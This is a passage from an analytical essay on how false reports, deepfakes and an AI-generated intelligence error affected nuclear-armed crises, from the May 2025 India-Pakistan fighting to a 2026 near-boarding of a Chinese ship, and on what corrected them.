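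The false report most directly about nuclear matters also spread after the fighting. Around midnight on 12 May, several prominent Indian accounts published nearly identical posts about a radiation leak in Pakistan, with hospital photographs from the coronavirus pandemic and a forged government letter. Others claimed that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied that India had struck the hills, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, said that week that it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Had the same rumor spread three days earlier, while missiles were still landing, Pakistanis could have taken it as a sign that India was trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal.

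### Whether disinformation could have led to nuclear war

In a SIPRI paper, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) warned that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one. The warning is one paragraph long and relies on press reports. They include a statement by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, that the armed forces spent 15 per cent of their time during the operation countering fake news. This diverted effort, but it suggests that the military was rejecting false stories, not acting on them. Wan does not identify any leader who believed a fabricated report or any decision that such a report changed.

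Real events explain the known decisions better than fabricated or false reports do. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters, in an interview carried by the newspaper BusinessWorld, that India's strike on the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad "left us with no option but to retaliate". The strike also created a risk of misunderstanding without any forgery. The base is just over a mile from the military organisation that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Christopher Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

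McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concluded that both sides believed they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. That confidence made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. Most of her interviewees were outside government during the crisis, and people who survive a crisis tend to remember being in control. But the Stimson Center reached a similar conclusion from the military record, although it found that each side's choices sometimes surprised the other.

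The way the fighting ended also suggests that leaders knew roughly what was happening. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director-general of military operations phoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at five o'clock Indian time. American officials had spent the previous day or so pressing both governments. Vice President JD Vance had called the conflict "none of our business" on 8 May but phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi the next day. In January 2026, General Upendra Dwivedi, India's army chief, said that nobody had raised a nuclear threat in the military talks and that the nuclear rhetoric came from Pakistani politicians, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026).

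Indian and American leaders each have a reason to slant their accounts of the conflict. According to the Foreign Affairs essay *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), Donald Trump said in his 2026 State of the Union address that it "would have been a nuclear war" without American efforts. He gets more credit if the danger was great. India rejects outside mediation, so it prefers an account in which the danger was small and the two armies ended the fighting themselves. Disinformation doesn't have an important role in either account.

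Leaders who did not believe the fakes could still have come under pressure from a public that did. Khan and colleagues assert that disinformation fed into escalation, but their evidence consists of posts rather than leaders' decisions. False reports of victory can make it easier or harder for a government to stop fighting. A public that thinks its army has already won may let the government stop, and both governments did declare victory. But viewers who had just heard that Islamabad was falling had reason to ask why India would accept a ceasefire. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, Indian nationalists abused him so heavily online that he locked his X account. The ceasefire survived, but a government with a weaker hold on power might have found their anger harder to ignore.

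In June 2025, SIPRI blamed the danger on a combination of disinformation and strikes on nuclear-related military sites, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*. But a year later it wrote that both sides took "deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level", as quoted in Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026). The 2025 account is the most plausible explanation of how things might have gone wrong, because a rumor about the Kirana Hills would have been far more frightening on the morning of the Nur Khan strike. Wan's claim that disinformation could have contributed to a wider war is reasonable, but the evidence does not support saying it could "easily" have done so.

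### False reports of upheaval in China and Russia

The rumor of a coup against Xi Jinping in September 2022 spread without the use of AI. Xi had returned from a summit in Uzbekistan on 16 September and then stopped appearing in public, probably because of China's quarantine rules. By 24 September, social media users were claiming that he was under house arrest. They cited cancelled flights and a video of military vehicles, supposedly part of an 80-kilometre column heading to Beijing. Accounts run by Chinese exiles promoted the story, and it became especially popular in India, where the politician Subramanian Swamy shared it as a rumor worth checking.

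No government is known to have believed the coup rumor. Foreign specialists noted that officials in Beijing were behaving normally and that a party congress was only weeks away. State television showed Xi visiting an exhibition on 27 September, and the next month he won a third term as party leader. The Chinese government did not need to issue a denial, which might have drawn more attention to the rumor. But this correction depended on Xi being well enough to appear. If he had been seriously ill, the government would have stayed silent, and outsiders could not have quickly told an illness from a coup.

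On 5 June 2023, hackers broke into radio and television broadcasts in Russian regions near Ukraine and aired a fake address by Vladimir Putin. A voice like his announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three border regions, ordered a general mobilisation and told residents to move deeper into Russia. Fighters based in Ukraine really had crossed the border in the preceding days, which made the announcement more plausible than it would have been a month earlier.

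One affected broadcaster said the interruption lasted about 40 minutes. The Kremlin called the address a fake the same day, and regional officials told residents to stay calm. Some listeners may have believed it, but there are no reports of mass flight or of army units acting on it. Russian commanders get their orders through military channels, and a mobilisation order would have been followed by paperwork and phone calls, which did not happen.

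A similar broadcast might have done more harm nineteen days later, during the Wagner mutiny, when some Russian officers were unsure whom to obey. A convincing address in which Putin accepted Prigozhin's demands could have kept them waiting longer, and a genuine denial would have been hard to tell from another fake. No one is known to have tried this. The broadcast and the mutiny happened so close together that the absence of a combined case is little evidence of how one would turn out.

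### Falsehoods that reached officials

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published a story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story was a crude fabrication that attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post seven months earlier. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister then and in 2025, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

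Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that nobody had made the threat. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, so the ministry had to reach Asif through the same public platform. He then wrote that Pakistan's weapons were purely for deterrence. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, and there is no sign that either changed its nuclear posture. Still, a minister with a formal role in Pakistan's nuclear command had made a nuclear threat because of a story his staff could have disproved in minutes. He does not seem to have become much more careful about sources. When CNN asked him in May 2025 for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he said it was all over social media.

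On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told several of them that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb" on its own territory. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim within a day. The Russian foreign ministry published photographs as evidence, but the Slovenian government recognised one as its own 2010 photograph of smoke detectors. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect the sites Russia had named, and on 3 November the agency reported no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

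No Western government is known to have believed Shoigu. The claim was dangerous because Russia might have been preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon itself. American officials later told journalists that senior Russian commanders had discussed that autumn when and how they might use one. A government facing such a claim has to work out why the other side made it, even after showing that it is false. Some Russian leaders may also have believed their own intelligence services, in which case the inspections gave them a way to change their minds.

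Of these cases, only the false American report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is known to have set a military operation in motion. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the account of CNN's four anonymous sources. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

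The second step may have mattered as much as the first, because officers who receive a report in the usual format tend to assume that someone has done the usual work. When officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake, aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board. It is not publicly known how long commanders believed the report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment, so the account depends on the four sources. They also described similar earlier errors, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

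The case involved no domestic unrest or intent to deceive, so it provides no evidence about propaganda or about whether unrest makes such errors more likely.

### Whether information campaigns change crises

In a 2023 book, Freedman and Williams argued that information campaigns have had little influence on crises compared with military and economic power. They studied the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, the American–Iranian crisis of 2020, China's messages about the coronavirus, and Russia's conflict with Ukraine from 2013 to 2023. They found that campaigns work best on a government's own citizens, because unfamiliar foreign sources seldom change people's views. Campaigns abroad did best where they aggravated an existing quarrel, as Russia's did in the 2016 American election. Even then, the governments running them could not predict or control the results.

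Freedman and Williams allow that a campaign at home could create enthusiasm for war that pushes an authoritarian leader to escalate, and that one country may misread a message meant for another's public. One of their most worrying examples involves a genuine message. During the tension with North Korea, Trump planned to announce on Twitter that the families of American troops were leaving South Korea. North Korea could have taken this as a sign of an imminent attack, and aides talked him out of it. A leader's own words can alarm a rival more than a forgery because the rival knows the leader can act on them.

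The public campaigns since then mostly support their view. Far more falsehoods circulated in May 2025 than in 2019, but their audience was mainly each country's own citizens, and the decisions that can be traced followed real attacks. The Xi rumor and the fake Putin address led to no known military response. Shoigu's claim got the attention of several governments only because Russia had nuclear weapons and an army in Ukraine.

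The Chinese ship is harder to fit into Freedman and Williams's argument, because their book is about messages that governments and citizens send to the public. A report inside a military network does not have to compete with thousands of other posts or overcome readers' distrust of foreigners, and officers are supposed to act on it. Asif's mistake in 2016 was partly of this kind too, since only one minister had to believe an obscure website. Even if Freedman and Williams are right about public opinion, their argument may offer too little reassurance about errors and forgeries that reach a few officials directly. Of all these cases, the ship comes closest to Herbert Lin's scenarios of contaminated intelligence.

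All the cases also ended well, which is partly why outsiders know about them. If officials acted on a false report and never learned it was false, their decision would look ordinary in the record.

### What corrected the errors

| False report | Who believed it | Time to correction | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli nuclear threat, 2016 | Pakistan's defence minister | About a day after he replied | A public denial by Israel |
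| Coup against Xi, 2022 | Social media users | About three days | Xi's appearance on television |
| Ukrainian dirty bomb, 2022 | No Western government | Within a day; 11 days for inspectors' findings | Western intelligence, then inspections |
| Putin's martial law, 2023 | Some local listeners, perhaps | Less than a day | A Kremlin denial |
| Attack on Karachi, 2025 | Many Indian viewers | Nearly 12 hours until one anchor apologised | Denials by the port and the Indian navy |
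| Nuclear cargo, 2026 | An analyst and US commanders | Not public | Officials reread the original intelligence |

Hotlines did more than anything else to end the fighting in 2025, but they corrected few false reports. They also depend on both sides wanting to talk. India's director-general of military operations said he tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes on 7 May, but was brusquely refused and warned that retaliation was coming. When an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, India had a working hotline but took two days to admit publicly what had happened. China had cancelled several military talks with the United States the month before the Xi rumor to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In a real coup, the officer who answers the hotline might not know who is in charge, or might be one of the plotters.

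False reports can also spread by phone. Shoigu used official calls to spread the dirty bomb story, although those calls also let Western ministers tell him immediately that they did not believe it. In an older and more alarming case, during the November 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai, someone pretending to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan's air force went on high alert for about 24 hours, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The American secretary of state then asked the real minister about the call, and he denied making it. Voice cloning makes such a hoax easier, so leaders need a way to confirm who is calling, such as hanging up and calling back on a number they already have.

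Rapid denial works best when it comes from the person who could confirm the false story. In March 2022, hackers aired a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to surrender, and he quickly answered with a video of his own. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake might appear, so the public was already suspicious. A denial from an enemy is much less persuasive. Karachi's port managers knew best whether anyone had bombed their port, but Indian newspapers were not inclined to believe them. The Indian navy's denial was more persuasive because the navy was giving up credit for a victory.

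When a government hides true information, its people have less reason to believe it when it calls other reports false. India would not confirm losing aircraft during the fighting, and it temporarily blocked The Wire after the news site reported a Pakistani claim about a downed jet, according to South Asian Voices. General Chauhan acknowledged some losses on 31 May, after weeks of official silence. For nuclear rumors, an outside body may be more credible, as the IAEA was on the supposed radiation leak. But the IAEA cannot inspect Pakistan's weapons, and an inspection like the one in Ukraine takes longer than a four-day conflict.

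India and Pakistan could use their existing channels to check nuclear rumors. A 2007 agreement already requires each to tell the other immediately about an accident involving its nuclear weapons. They could also promise to answer questions about rumored leaks, warhead movements or coups, on a line that stays open even when their politicians are not speaking. South Asian Voices proposes bilateral or multilateral watchdogs to flag AI-made content as it appears, and Wan proposes that states update their crisis agreements for new technology. A narrow promise about nuclear rumors has a better chance than a joint watchdog, which seems unlikely between governments that both tolerated false stories when the stories helped them.

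Source checks would have helped most with the errors that reached officials. Asif would have learned from one search that Ya'alon was no longer minister. If the ship report had carried a label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, someone would probably have checked the cargo list sooner. Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

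A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose 20 false reports a year reach a command and one check catches 90 per cent of them, so that two get through. An equally good, independent second check would reduce this to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. But if the second checker only reread the chatbot's summary, both checks would tend to miss the same errors, and the number could stay close to two. The officials who stopped the boarding succeeded because they went back to the original intelligence.

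Such checks take time. A ship stays at sea for days, so there could be a few hours to verify a report about its cargo. Commanders who suspect that missiles are on their way have minutes, and would have to rely on whatever independent sensors and checks they had set up beforehand.
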